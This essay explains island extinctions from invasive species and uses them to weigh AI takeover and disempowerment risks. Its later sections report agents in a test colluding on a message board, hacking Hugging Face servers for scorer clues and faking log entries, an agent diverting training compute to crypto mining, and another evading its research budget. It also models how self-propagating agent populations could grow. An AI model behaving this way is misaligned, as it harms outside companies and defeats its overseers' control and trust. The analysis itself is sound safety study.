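### One population or ten

Suppose an invader has a 50% chance of eliminating each population of a species, independently of the others. A species with only one population, on a single island, has a 50% chance of going extinct. A species with ten populations goes extinct only if it loses all ten, which has a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. The island species is about 500 times as likely to go extinct, although every population is equally vulnerable. The two risks would be equal only if the invader had about a 93% chance of eliminating each of the ten populations.

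Many threatened island species breed on only one island, so losing that population would make them extinct. Spatz, Zilliacus and colleagues found 1,189 Endangered or Critically Endangered vertebrates that breed on islands, and 829 of them (70%) breed on a single island. The share is highest among amphibians (87%) and lowest among birds (51%). Ninety-nine of the 1,189 species had lost a total of 273 island populations but survived elsewhere. The Polynesian ground dove, for instance, has disappeared from 80% of its islands.

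These figures partly reflect how the IUCN classifies species, since a small range is one of its grounds for listing a species as threatened. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the species listed for that reason. Among the remaining island species, those with smaller ranges still faced a higher risk, whether they were birds, mammals, reptiles or amphibians.

Manne, Brooks and Pimm compared island and mainland birds with ranges of similar size in *Relative risk of extinction of passerine birds on continents and islands* (1999). They examined nearly 2,300 songbirds in the Americas, according to the University of Arkansas' *Researchers find extinction-threatened bird species in unexpected places*. For a given range size, island species were less likely to be threatened than species of the continental lowlands. This is the opposite of what we would expect if island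 birds were inherently weaker. But the study measured current risk, not past extinctions, and the most vulnerable island songbirds may have died out before it was done.

### When one invader reaches every population

The probability of 0.001 is correct only if the populations survive or disappear independently, which is unrealistic if the same predator or disease spreads across the whole range. Suppose that each of the ten populations still has a 50% chance of disappearing, but that sometimes a single event determines whether all ten survive or all ten disappear.

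| Chance that all ten share one fate | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% |

A small chance that all ten populations survive or die out together removes most of the protection that having ten provides. If they always do, the species is as likely to go extinct as one that lives on a single island.

Invaders often reach every population of an island species. Spatz, Zilliacus and colleagues found invasive vertebrates on all the breeding islands of 87% of the highly threatened species. Many of these species breed on only one island. But even if invaders had reached every single-island species, the 87% must also include about 200 of the 360 species that breed on more than one. Some of those 200 may still have a safe population, because the invaders may differ from island to island and some may do little harm.

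### Small numbers, no neighbours and no refuge

A small island usually holds fewer animals than a large one, so a storm or a run of bad breeding seasons is more likely to wipe them out. McCreless and colleagues found mixed support for this. After accounting for the effects of people and invasive mammals, they found that flying birds and flightless mammals were at greater risk on smaller islands, but amphibians, reptiles, bats and flightless birds were at greater risk on larger ones.

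The paper suggests several reasons for the unexpected result. Larger islands tend to have more people, and the model included only whether people were present, not their number or how much forest they had cleared. Biologists also survey large islands more thoroughly, so they are more likely to notice a loss there. In theory, small populations are at greater risk of extinction, but island size is a poor measure of that risk.

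An island's distance from other populations explains why losses become permanent better than it explains why they happen. If hunters wipe out a bird in one continental valley and then leave, birds from the next valley can move in. Across a sea, people may have to bring them back. Conservationists have re-established the Raso lark on Santa Luzia, in Cape Verde, and Holmes and colleagues describe similar efforts for the Floreana mockingbird and the Socorro dove. Nearby populations help much less while an invader remains, because it can kill the newcomers too.

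In the same model, rats did more damage on small islands, while no other introduced mammal's effect depended on island size. One possible reason is that prey have fewer refuges on small islands. Rats may also become denser there and eliminate their prey faster.

Nesting high in a tree may not protect birds from rats. Zhang and colleagues describe tree-nesting songbirds on Norfolk Island, in the South Pacific, and on Minami-Daitō, in Japan. Ship rats reached their nests at any height if branches connected the nests to the surrounding vegetation.

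### Animals that evolved without mammal predators

Many island birds evolved where no mammal hunted them. Some became flightless or tame, and some came to nest on the ground or breed slowly. *From tameness to wariness*, a paper on Mediterranean lizards, explains that defences disappear where predators are scarce because animals that spend less time watching for predators and fleeing from them have more time to feed and mate, and so do better.

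In the predator model, tameness and flightlessness raise the predator's attack rate, and slow breeding lowers the prey's growth rate. Either change reduces the number of predators needed to eliminate the species. These traits can therefore make an island population more vulnerable than a mainland population of the same size. A small range alone does not have this effect.

Prey naivety is an animal's failure to recognize a new predator or respond to it effectively. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of island behaviour, cites a comparison of 14 species of kangaroos and their relatives, which were less wary and spent more time feeding on islands off Australia than on the mainland. Chipmunks on an island in Lake Michigan were also less vigilant than mainland ones, and camera traps confirmed that the island had fewer predators. The island chipmunks still adjusted their vigilance to the cover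 around them, so they had not lost all their caution.

Island animals can recognize some predators and be naive to others. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* found that island bandicoots were naive to dogs but mainland bandicoots were not, possibly because the mainland animals had historically lived alongside dingoes. It also cites evidence that a Pacific island skink responded to the smell of Pacific rats, which had lived beside it for thousands of years, but not to that of ship rats or cats.

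Some native species respond to invasive ones. *Native reptiles alter their foraging in the presence of the olfactory cues* describes native reptiles that changed how they fed when they smelled invasive mammals. Prey can learn, and the wariest individuals are more likely to survive and breed. But learning to fear cats is of limited use to a bird that can't fly, and a species on one small island may disappear before wariness spreads through the population.

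The effect of prey naivety is also hard to separate from the effect of predator numbers. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* attributes the losses both to poor defences and to the high densities that introduced predators can reach away from their own predators, competitors and parasites. A seabird colony might collapse because the birds ignore rats, because there are too many rats for any defence to work, or both.

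Szabo and colleagues found disproportionately many extinctions among rails, which include many flightless island species, but also among parrots, pigeons and finches, most of which can fly.

Native species can be naive about competitors too. *Knocking on Heaven's Door* defines competitive naivety as an inability to recognize a new competitor and respond to it effectively. Recognizing a competitor helps an animal avoid a fight, but it helps much less if the competitor has already eaten the food. Naivety therefore probably matters less in resource competition than in predation.

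### Where the island pattern breaks down

Island plants can have ranges as small as those of island birds and be just as isolated, yet few have gone extinct. Leclerc, Courchamp and Bellard (2018), in *Insular threat associations within taxa worldwide*, analysed Red List entries for 249 extinct and 4,127 threatened island species. Plants made up 10.5% of the extinct species and 39.7% of the threatened ones. The IUCN has assessed plants less completely than birds, so these shares are rough.

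The survival of so many plants shows that a small range is not enough to cause extinction. A species that lives on only one island goes extinct if it is lost there, but something still has to eliminate it, and predators have been much more likely than competitors to do so. Some plant extinctions may also still be to come, because plants can live a long time and persist as seeds.

Ian Atkinson suggested in 1985 that introduced rats did less damage to birds on islands with native rats or land crabs, because the birds there had already evolved some defence against nest raiders. These islands are just as isolated as others, which supports the idea that the birds' history with such animals matters. McCreless and colleagues mention another possibility, that native rodents and predators on larger islands limit the numbers of introduced rats. Larger islands also have more refuges, so we can't tell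 from the study's results which of these protects the birds.

Mammal extinctions on mainland Australia are harder to explain by isolation. Some of the extinct species had enormous ranges, but cats and foxes spread throughout those ranges, so having many populations gave little protection. Isolation even saved some of the extinct mammals' close relatives, which survived on islands that the predators had not reached.

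Australia's mammals had also lived with native predators, including dingoes, but they may have been naive to cats and foxes in particular, or too small and slow-breeding to withstand them. Zhang and colleagues found that invasive species were listed as a threat to extinct continental mammals worldwide far more often than expected by chance. Invaders can therefore cause extinctions on continents when they reach enough of a species' range.

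Amphibians are another exception. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in extinction risk between island amphibians and other amphibians, although the difference was clear for birds, mammals and reptiles. They suggest that disease, pollution and climate change affect amphibians on islands and continents alike. The chytrid fungus has spread around the world partly through trade, so living on a continent offers little protection from it. There may also be an undetected difference, because biologists know too little about many amphibians to assess their risk.

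### Earlier extinctions and other causes

Counts of extinctions since 1500 leave out many of the most vulnerable island species. These include most of the birds, mainly rails, that disappeared from Pacific islands after people first settled there. An island that people settled early may therefore seem safe because its surviving birds are the ones that can live with rats and hunters.

This bias also affects comparisons over time. Szabo and colleagues found that bird extinctions on islands peaked between 1875 and 1925 and then declined, while extinctions on continents kept rising until the end of the twentieth century. Islands may have become safer, or their most vulnerable species may have already died out. Among living vertebrate species, 34% of those found only on islands are threatened, compared with 19% of the rest, a much smaller gap than the tenfold difference in extinctions.

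People also hunted island animals and cleared their habitat at about the time invaders arrived. Szabo and colleagues listed invaders as a cause of 58% of 141 bird species extinctions and hunting as a cause of 52%, so at least 15 species suffered from both. People killed dodos, for example, and also brought predators to their island.

Leclerc and colleagues examined how often such threats occurred together. They sorted the threats in the Red List entries into 11 kinds and linked each species to every threat listed for it. For extinct island species, invasions made up 50% of the links, hunting and other exploitation of wildlife 24%, and farming 13%.

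| | Extinct species | Threatened species |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of threats per species | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Share of species with one of the three main threats acting alone | 57% | 15% |
| Share of species with at least one of those threats acting in combination | 40% | 75% |

This table may overstate how often invaders alone drove island species extinct. Leclerc and colleagues warn that few written records exist of species that vanished more than a century ago, and that assessors sometimes list only the most likely cause. A bird that hunters and rats wiped out together in 1780 could easily appear in the register under rats alone. The species most vulnerable to a single threat may also have disappeared first, leaving those that only several threats together can endanger.

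More than half the islands that McCreless and colleagues studied had no permanent residents, and their model still linked rats and cats to losses of native species there. Farming and towns are unlikely to explain those losses, although sailors or hunters could have visited before the records began.

### Easier to invade or easier to damage

Islands might lose more species because newcomers establish there more easily, or because those that establish do more harm. Simberloff (1995), in *Why Do Introduced Species Appear to Devastate Islands More Than Mainland Areas?*, argued that there were far too few data to judge either claim properly. People often don't record failed introductions. Suppose an island and a nearby mainland each have 50 alien bird species. If people released 100 species on the island and 500 on the mainland, half succeeded on the island and only a tenth on the mainland, but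 without records of the failures the two would seem equally easy to invade.

The evidence of damage was also weaker than many people assumed. Biologists often claimed that an introduced species had displaced a native one because the introduced species increased while the native declined, without an experiment or close observation. Simberloff added that nearly every kind of damage seen on islands had also occurred on mainlands, so any difference is in how often it happens.

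Simberloff thought that the absence of whole groups, such as land mammals, does more to make islands easy to invade than their smaller number of species. A goat released on an island without large predators is more likely to survive, and the plants it eats have never been exposed to browsing mammals. A missing group can therefore make an island both easier to invade and easier to damage.

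## The argument from invasive species to AI agents

Several writers on AI risk have compared AI agents to invasive species to explain how agents could displace people without setting out to harm them. Most of them stress competition for resources, but invasive predators have driven far more native species extinct than invasive competitors have.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prefer the comparison with invasive species to that of predator and prey. They write that predators and prey have different niches, whereas companies design AI systems to occupy the human niche by doing work that people do. When an invader outcompetes a native species, the native tends to end up "in a diminished role, if it survives at all".

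Bengio and colleagues also write that a predator can't hunt its prey to extinction, because it needs the prey to survive. This is true of specialist predators in simple models, but not of rats, cats or Nile perch, which had other food. Although Bengio and colleagues concede that many species have lacked such protection, they set aside predators, the more dangerous kind of invader, partly for this mistaken reason.

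They cite *The evolutionary impact of invasive species* (Mooney and Cleland, 2001) for the effects of competition. It lists competitive exclusion and niche displacement among the ways invaders have changed the evolution of native species, but notes that the direct evidence varies in quality. A native species that has lost one habitat to a rival, or changed its diet to avoid competing with one, has a diminished role but is not extinct, so these examples give little support to the words "if it survives at all".

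Other writers add natural selection to the comparison. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Bengio and colleagues draw on his work when they warn that rivalry between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AIs, which might eventually outcompete people. Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist, likened self-replicating AIs to "viruses or other invasive organisms" and warned that they could spread uncontrollably and deplete the Earth's resources. His comparison includes harms other than competition, since viruses harm people by infecting them.

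The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the idea in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo evolution. People and AI systems already share energy, computing power and data. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the paper's warning that an AI that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources people need to survive. In a statement published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry said that evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans". The record of introduced competitors contains many more examples of domination than of replacement.

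The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thought that the paper overstated how close it was. He described AI as domesticated, not feral. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. *The Selfish Machine*, a critique of Hendrycks, also accepts that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. Domestication offers only limited reassurance, since five of the thirteen invaders that Smith linked to the most extinctions are domestic animals (cats, goats, pigs, dogs and sheep).

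### A reassuring argument

The weak record of competitors could support a more hopeful conclusion than any of these writers reach:

1. Introduced competitors rarely drive native species extinct.
2. Some AI agents would only compete with people for resources.
3. The reasons native species survive their competitors would also protect people.
4. Such agents are therefore less likely to cause human extinction than agents that attack people.

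Davis, and Sax and Gaines, defended the first statement for plants and animals. The other three statements are a reconstruction of how someone could extend their finding to AI. Neither these ecologists nor Bengio's team has made this argument. It depends most on the third statement, because without it the first applies only to other species.

### Different needs

Native species often survive invading competitors because the invaders run short of what they need themselves before they use up what the natives need. The needs of people and machines differ more than those of two grass species. People need food, drinkable water, breathable air and a tolerable climate, while machines need electricity, metals, cooling and space.

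AI agents and people both need land and power, so they could compete for them even though agents don't eat. Similarly, *The impacts of biological invasions* notes that species at different levels of the food chain can compete if, for instance, they nest in the same places.

An agent that can use many kinds of land and energy also weakens this protection. In the competition model, a rare native recovers only if $\alpha K_V/K_N$ is less than 1, where $\alpha$ is how much one invader crowds the natives compared with one native, and $K_V$ and $K_N$ are the carrying capacities for invaders and natives. If a region could support 100 times as many machines as people, a small human population would recover only if each machine crowded people less than a hundredth as much as another person would. Even if each machine took very little from people, all of them together could leave people with too little.

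Having more options could also make the agent less of a problem. If it had plenty of desert sunlight, it might have no use for wheat fields. The outcome depends on whether the resources that are easiest for the agent to get are ones people need, as electricity from existing power stations clearly is.

### Refuges

Native species also survive in places where they do better than the invader, as California's native plants do on poor serpentine soil. Trade-offs usually keep any one species from doing best everywhere.

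People can free an invader from those limits. Catford and colleagues give the example of the Mexican petunia, which gardeners grow in Florida. Stormwater carries its seeds into nearby floodplain forests, where it forms dense stands that displace native plants. The gardens keep supplying seed even if the plant does badly in the forest. Companies similarly pay to build and run copies of an AI system, so the number of copies doesn't depend on whether the system could sustain itself.

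Developers can also remove some trade-offs by design. Engineers can build different machines for deserts, cold regions and the seabed and run the same software on all of them, whereas a grass can't switch between roots for wet ground and roots for dry rock as needed. Physical limits would remain, since every machine needs energy and gives off heat. People might therefore keep some places that are too remote or poor in resources to be worth taking.

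Those places would protect the human species much better than they would protect most people. A few thousand subsistence farmers might survive in mountain valleys with no power lines. The residents of a city of ten million can't move there, because they depend on food, fuel and medicines that arrive through networks they share with everyone else, and possibly with the agent.

Refuges can also fail when a new threat appears. Nature Asia describes an experiment with lizards in which brown anoles lived near the ground, while green anoles lived higher up and ate different food. When researchers introduced a ground-dwelling predator, the brown anoles moved into the trees. On two of the four islands with both introduced species, the green anoles died out because the two anoles were competing for the same food. People could likewise live safely beside a competing agent until a war or another agent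 forced them to depend on the resources the first agent used.

### Relief for the survivors

When a native population becomes rare, its surviving members usually face less competition, because most of it came from their own species. People who live off the land would get some of the same relief. If half of them died, the survivors would have twice as much land each, unless the AI agent took it.

People who live on wages might not be helped by becoming fewer. Suppose an AI can do a job for $2, while a person can do three such jobs a day and needs $10 a day to live. Employers have no reason to pay the person more than $2 a job, so the person earns at most $6 a day, less than they need. This is true whether eight billion people want the work or eight thousand, as long as the AI can do all of it. A bird species hunted by rats that have other food is in a similar position, because becoming rare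 doesn't help it either.

People could have income other than wages. Survivors might inherit land and company shares, so each would own more as the population shrank. Governments could also tax the AI's output and pay people from it. Either source would protect people only while they could enforce their claims.

People who rely on hospitals, power grids and specialist suppliers may find life harder as the population falls, because fewer people share the fixed costs. For example, a water system that costs $1 million a year costs each household $10 if it serves 100,000 households, but $1,000 if it serves 1,000. In the competition model, by contrast, life gets easier for the surviving natives as others disappear.

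### Predation is not a motive

Counts of extinctions classify harm by mechanism, such as eating native species, infecting them or using up their food. Hostile and competing AI agents differ in their goals. A cat kills a wren without malice, and a fungus has no attitude towards the frog it infects. The high death toll from introduced predators is therefore no evidence that hostile agents would be more dangerous than indifferent ones.

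| Mechanism | Example in nature | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Using up a shared resource | An alien tree shades native seedlings | Buying the electricity that people need |
| Attacking or excluding a rival | House geckos drive night geckos from hiding places | Disabling people who could cut off its power |
| Changing the habitat | Alien plants make fires more frequent | Covering farmland with machinery |
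| Living off the victim | Cats eat birds | Stealing people's money |

An AI agent seeking resources could use all four. Interference competition, which means attacking a rival, can be as violent as predation. Argentine ants, for example, raid the nests of native ants.

Bengio and colleagues explain how an AI agent could attack people without malice. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, but people can switch it off. The agent might therefore try to end its dependence on people, then stop them from interfering. In the extreme case, killing everyone would remove the threat for good. An agent that began by taking only land and computing power could become deadly once people tried to stop it.

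This makes it hard to rely on the claim that some agents would "only compete". That claim would be safest to assume if the agent were too weak to resist people, or if its goal included accepting their decisions. The extinction counts also provide little evidence about interference, because they don't separate competitors that attacked native species from those that only took their food.

### What people did to other species' habitats

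When farmers clear a forest to grow wheat, they take light, water and soil that the trees were using. This resembles resource competition, but the Red List records it as agriculture, so the loss would not appear in a count of introduced predators and competitors.

The omission matters because people, like capable AI agents but unlike grey squirrels, can take over nearly any kind of land. Farming contributed to about a fifth of the extinctions in Smith's analysis, so if assessors recorded land clearance as competition from people, competition would look much more dangerous than it does in the counts of invaders. The usual classification is still reasonable, because a farmer who burns a forest kills the trees directly rather than through competition from crops.

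Bengio and colleagues cite the current loss of species to human activities as an example of extinction without intent. This is a better precedent than the competition between native and alien plants, but it combines several kinds of harm. Hunters deliberately killed many of the lost species, and others died out because people had introduced rats, cats or diseases. Only some of the losses occurred because people used resources for something else.

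The precedent is partly encouraging for people. Species that survive land clearance tend to be widespread, numerous and flexible in what they eat, as house sparrows are, and people fit that description well. But sparrows also benefit from the farms and towns that people build, and an AI agent might build nothing that people could live on.

### Trade and mutual benefit

Unlike native plants, people can bargain with a rival. Suppose an agent can make either 100 loaves or 100 computer chips a day, while a person can make either ten loaves or one chip. The agent is better at both, but it gives up only one loaf to make a chip, while the person gives up ten. If the agent swaps one chip for five of the person's loaves, both gain.

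Economists call this comparative advantage. It shows that people can gain from trade, but not that they would earn enough to live on. The person also needs land and fuel to bake the ten loaves, and the agent might outbid them for both. Trade also requires that neither side can simply take what it wants. Bengio and colleagues expect any deal with a self-preserving agent to last only until the agent can take over, because such deals depend on a balance of power.

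In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) investigate when AI systems would evolve to benefit people. In their model, an AI that helps people reproduces less. Evolution can still favor helping if people restore the copies that have helped them, because copies of one AI share software and hardware and may all fail together.

A simple example shows how. Suppose that in a normal period each selfish copy leaves three new copies and each helpful one leaves two. In one period out of five, a failure shuts everything down. People then restore the helpful copies, which leave one each, while the selfish ones leave none. If a share $f$ of the copies is helpful, the long-run growth rate is

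$$0.8\ln(3-f) + 0.2\ln f$$

This is highest when $f$ is 0.6. A line with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure, and a line with only helpful copies grows more slowly than the mixture.

Suppose selfish copies can repair themselves well enough that every two of them leave one new copy after a failure. If nothing else changes, the best value of $f$ drops to zero, and selection no longer favours helping people as insurance, even though people are as willing to help as before.

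Lo and Zhao find that mutual benefit can fail in other ways. People have a limited capacity to restore AI systems, so as the systems multiply, there is less of it for each one. People must also work out which systems deserve help, and those who don't still get much of the benefit when others do. Even if some helpful behaviour survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from shrinking.

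The model's most encouraging result is that, under its assumptions, AI systems that can't restore themselves can't drive people extinct, because they weaken as the human population falls. They are like a specialist predator that runs short of prey. An AI that can maintain its own power stations and factories is more like a cat that can live on rabbits when native prey becomes scarce.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) also treats mutual benefit between people and AI as possible but conditional on incentives and governance. In its simulations, the terms representing mutual benefit had the most influence on whether the two coexisted or one dominated. These results depend heavily on which terms the modellers included, and no one has measured the terms' real values.

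### Indifference and the cost of sparing people

An agent might also neither help nor bother people, just as many introduced plants grow among native ones with little effect on them. This could be stable if the agent had no use for what people need. It would be less stable if the agent kept expanding, because it could harm people without meaning to, as farmers harmed insects they were mostly indifferent to when they cleared forests.

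An AI agent could spare people by giving up very little. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so an agent that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. An agent confined to the Earth would give up a much larger share of its resources. An agent would also need a reason to give up even a tiny amount. Moving the South Island saddlebacks off Big South Cape cost New Zealand's government little, but officials did it only because some of them valued the birds.

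If AI agents compete, even a small difference in spending on people could matter. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to its people's pleasure. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, becomes more powerful, and might eventually conquer its rival and get rid of its own people.

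The strength of this argument depends on how the cost of supporting people grows. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 4% because it supports its people. After a century, the first is 2.6 times as large as the second. If people's needs instead stay the same, and take up 1% of the economy at the start, their share falls below 0.01% within a century of 5% growth. By then, a rival would gain almost nothing by neglecting them, so the danger would be greatest early on.

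### Losing influence without dying out

People could survive and still lose control of their future, even if no AI agent seizes power or attacks anyone. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this in 2025 as gradual disempowerment, which Lo and Zhao summarize as a slow erosion of human influence through growing reliance on AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People's losses of influence can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn most of their money through AI could use it to change laws in ways that make it harder for people to regain economic power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence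 could be permanent.

Retired people are a partial counterexample, since they have votes, pensions and legal rights without working. But other people's work pays for their pensions, and human officials, police and judges enforce their rights. The dispute is largely about whether rights would last if nearly everyone became economically unnecessary, and the record of invasive species can't settle that.

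The reassuring argument concerns only extinction, not severe decline. Introduced competitors have often severely reduced native species without wiping them out, as grey squirrels have done to red squirrels in England. If people resemble those natives, the same evidence that makes extinction look less likely gives some reason to expect that AI agents would leave people a smaller place in the world.

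### People compared with island species

Many endangered island animals live on one island and number in the hundreds. About eight billion people live on every continent except Antarctica, eat many kinds of food and survive in both deserts and the Arctic. A single clever predator or one bad storm couldn't kill all those people.

A large population also takes longer to die out. If the human population shrank by a steady 5% a year, about 615 million people would be left after 50 years, and the last person would die after roughly 450. A bird species with 1,000 members would disappear in about 135 years at the same rate. People could use the extra time to understand the cause and remove it, as they removed rats from islands. They could also refuse to build a dangerous agent, whereas the birds of Big South Cape could not stop rats from landing.

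Other comparisons are less favourable. People breed slowly, so their numbers would recover slowly even if the threat ended. They all live on one planet, so no population elsewhere could resettle it. Oceans would not stop a rival that can copy itself over computer networks, and countries share software, supply chains and an atmosphere. The loss of Australia's mammals suggests that a wide range gives little protection from a threat that can reach all of it.

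People today also have no experience with a competitor that can match them at planning and language. Modern humans once shared Europe and Asia with Neanderthals, who disappeared around 40,000 years ago, and researchers still dispute how far competition was responsible.

An island bird may fail to recognize a cat as dangerous. People can learn about a danger from theory and from others' experience before they meet it, but they may still recognize it too late. Rats left visible signs, such as gnawed potatoes and stripped wallpaper, but Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent weaker than people would have good reason to hide its goals until it became stronger.

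## What AI agents have done to obtain resources

Unlike rats and cats, AI agents leave logs of their actions and written reasoning, so investigators can examine whether an agent aimed to harm outsiders. In the best-documented incidents, the harm seems to have been a means to another goal or a side effect.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the agents could do, and it intended each agent to work alone, without the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

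According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were probably impossible. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it, and that request grew into a message board. Of the tasks agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the logs: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13 (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's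 technical report.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, which was enough to pass. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

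### What the agents were after

Wijk's team used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
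| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues do not list damaging Hugging Face among the reasons for the attack. Both they and OpenAI describe the attack as a way to pass a test, though OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His view is worth some consideration because he works for the company that was attacked.

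The agents attacked Hugging Face without malice. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another agent kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried to.

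Some agents stopped working on their tasks and gathered access and credentials for what they called the "collective". Bengio and colleagues would expect agents to try to keep running as well, but the evidence for that is mixed. Several agents risked ending their runs so that others could learn about the scorer, and one volunteer was asked in a message to accept "permadeath". Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they had little of their budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances.

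Breaking into a company's servers is closer to interference competition than to using up a shared resource. An earlier episode, in early July, was more like resource competition. Agents used a software service inside OpenAI so heavily that it stopped working.

The evidence about why the agents acted is weaker than the evidence about what they did. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long logs, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Some of the attacking agents ran on that same model, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They did not have time to check the 100 classifications carefully. About 7% of the logs also contained entries that agents had faked, although the fakes the investigators found were small tests. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what drove its behaviour.

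### Taking computing power

ROME is an AI agent that its developers trained on Alibaba Cloud servers. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), drew press attention in March 2026 because it describes an agent diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Mining means doing calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins, so stolen computing power can be turned into money.

The developers first learned of the problem when Alibaba's firewall reported suspicious traffic from their training servers. They suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting, but the alerts kept returning. When they compared the times with their own records, they found that the traffic coincided with certain training runs in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. Nobody had asked it to mine cryptocurrency, and its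 tasks did not require mining. In one run, it also opened a connection that could have let an outside computer control the server.

The matching times are reasonable evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but the evidence for mining is weaker. The developers first describe traffic "consistent with" mining and later state that mining took place. They don't report how much money or computing power was involved, how many episodes there were or who would have received the coins, and they include no extracts from the logs. No outside investigator is known to have confirmed the case.

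The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training. An instrumental action serves a further goal, but the developers don't identify one. The agent might have been gathering resources for later use, or repeating something from its training data while trying out actions at random. In either case, the developers paid for the computing power it used.

*RSIGym* (2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that had a fixed budget for research on improving AI systems. The agent found a way to use other models without drawing on that budget, and checked its balance before and after each request. A second AI system monitoring the run reported this, and the researchers stopped the experiment. By then the agent had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents. The checks suggest that it was testing whether the requests were free, but nobody can know how much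 it would have taken if the experiment had continued.

### When a population of agents could grow

These agents depended on computers that their developers or experimenters supplied. No publicly known AI agents have kept themselves running for long on resources taken from people. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models mathematically what that would require.

In the model, an agent belongs to the population if it is running and can help to add others. Agents could add members by taking over computers and starting new agents on them, or by recruiting agents that are already running. The population loses members when they run out of budget, lose access to their computers or get shut down. If the agents work together on one attempt at a time to add members, the population changes at the rate

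$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu\right]$$

- $N$ is the number of agents and $\tau$ is the average length of an attempt.
- $p(N)$ is the chance that an attempt by $N$ agents succeeds.
- $\kappa$ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success.
- $\mu$ is the share of agents lost during each attempt.

The population grows if $p(N)$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$. If 10% of the agents disappear during each attempt ($\mu = 0.1$) and a success adds one new agent for every two existing ones ($\kappa = 0.5$), the agents must succeed more than 20% of the time for the population to grow.

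If each agent worked alone, its chance of success would be the same however many others there were. A population of a thousand would shrink at the same percentage rate as a population of ten. Agents that collaborate can divide up the search for a way in and share what they find, so larger groups succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion:

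$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate of a test group of $N_0$ agents, and $\beta$ measures how much extra numbers help. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $\mu/\kappa$ gives the threshold:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_0\left(\frac{1 - p_0}{1 - \mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In their worked example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to hold steady, and $\beta$ is 0.035. Each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, so it takes about 463 agents to reach the 20% threshold. With the losses and gains assumed above, a population of 16 would shrink by 5% per attempt, while a population of 1,000 would grow by about 1%. A developer who tested only 16 agents could wrongly conclude that any number of them was safe.

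Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. This threshold depends on the number of invaders, whereas a disease can die out when there are too few hosts for it to infect.

The threshold is very sensitive to values that nobody has measured. The first row below is Crawley and Tanaka's case, and each other row changes one number in their formula.

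| $\beta$ | Success rate needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 20% | 463 agents |
| 0.07 | 20% | 86 |
| 0.0175 | 20% | About 13,400 |
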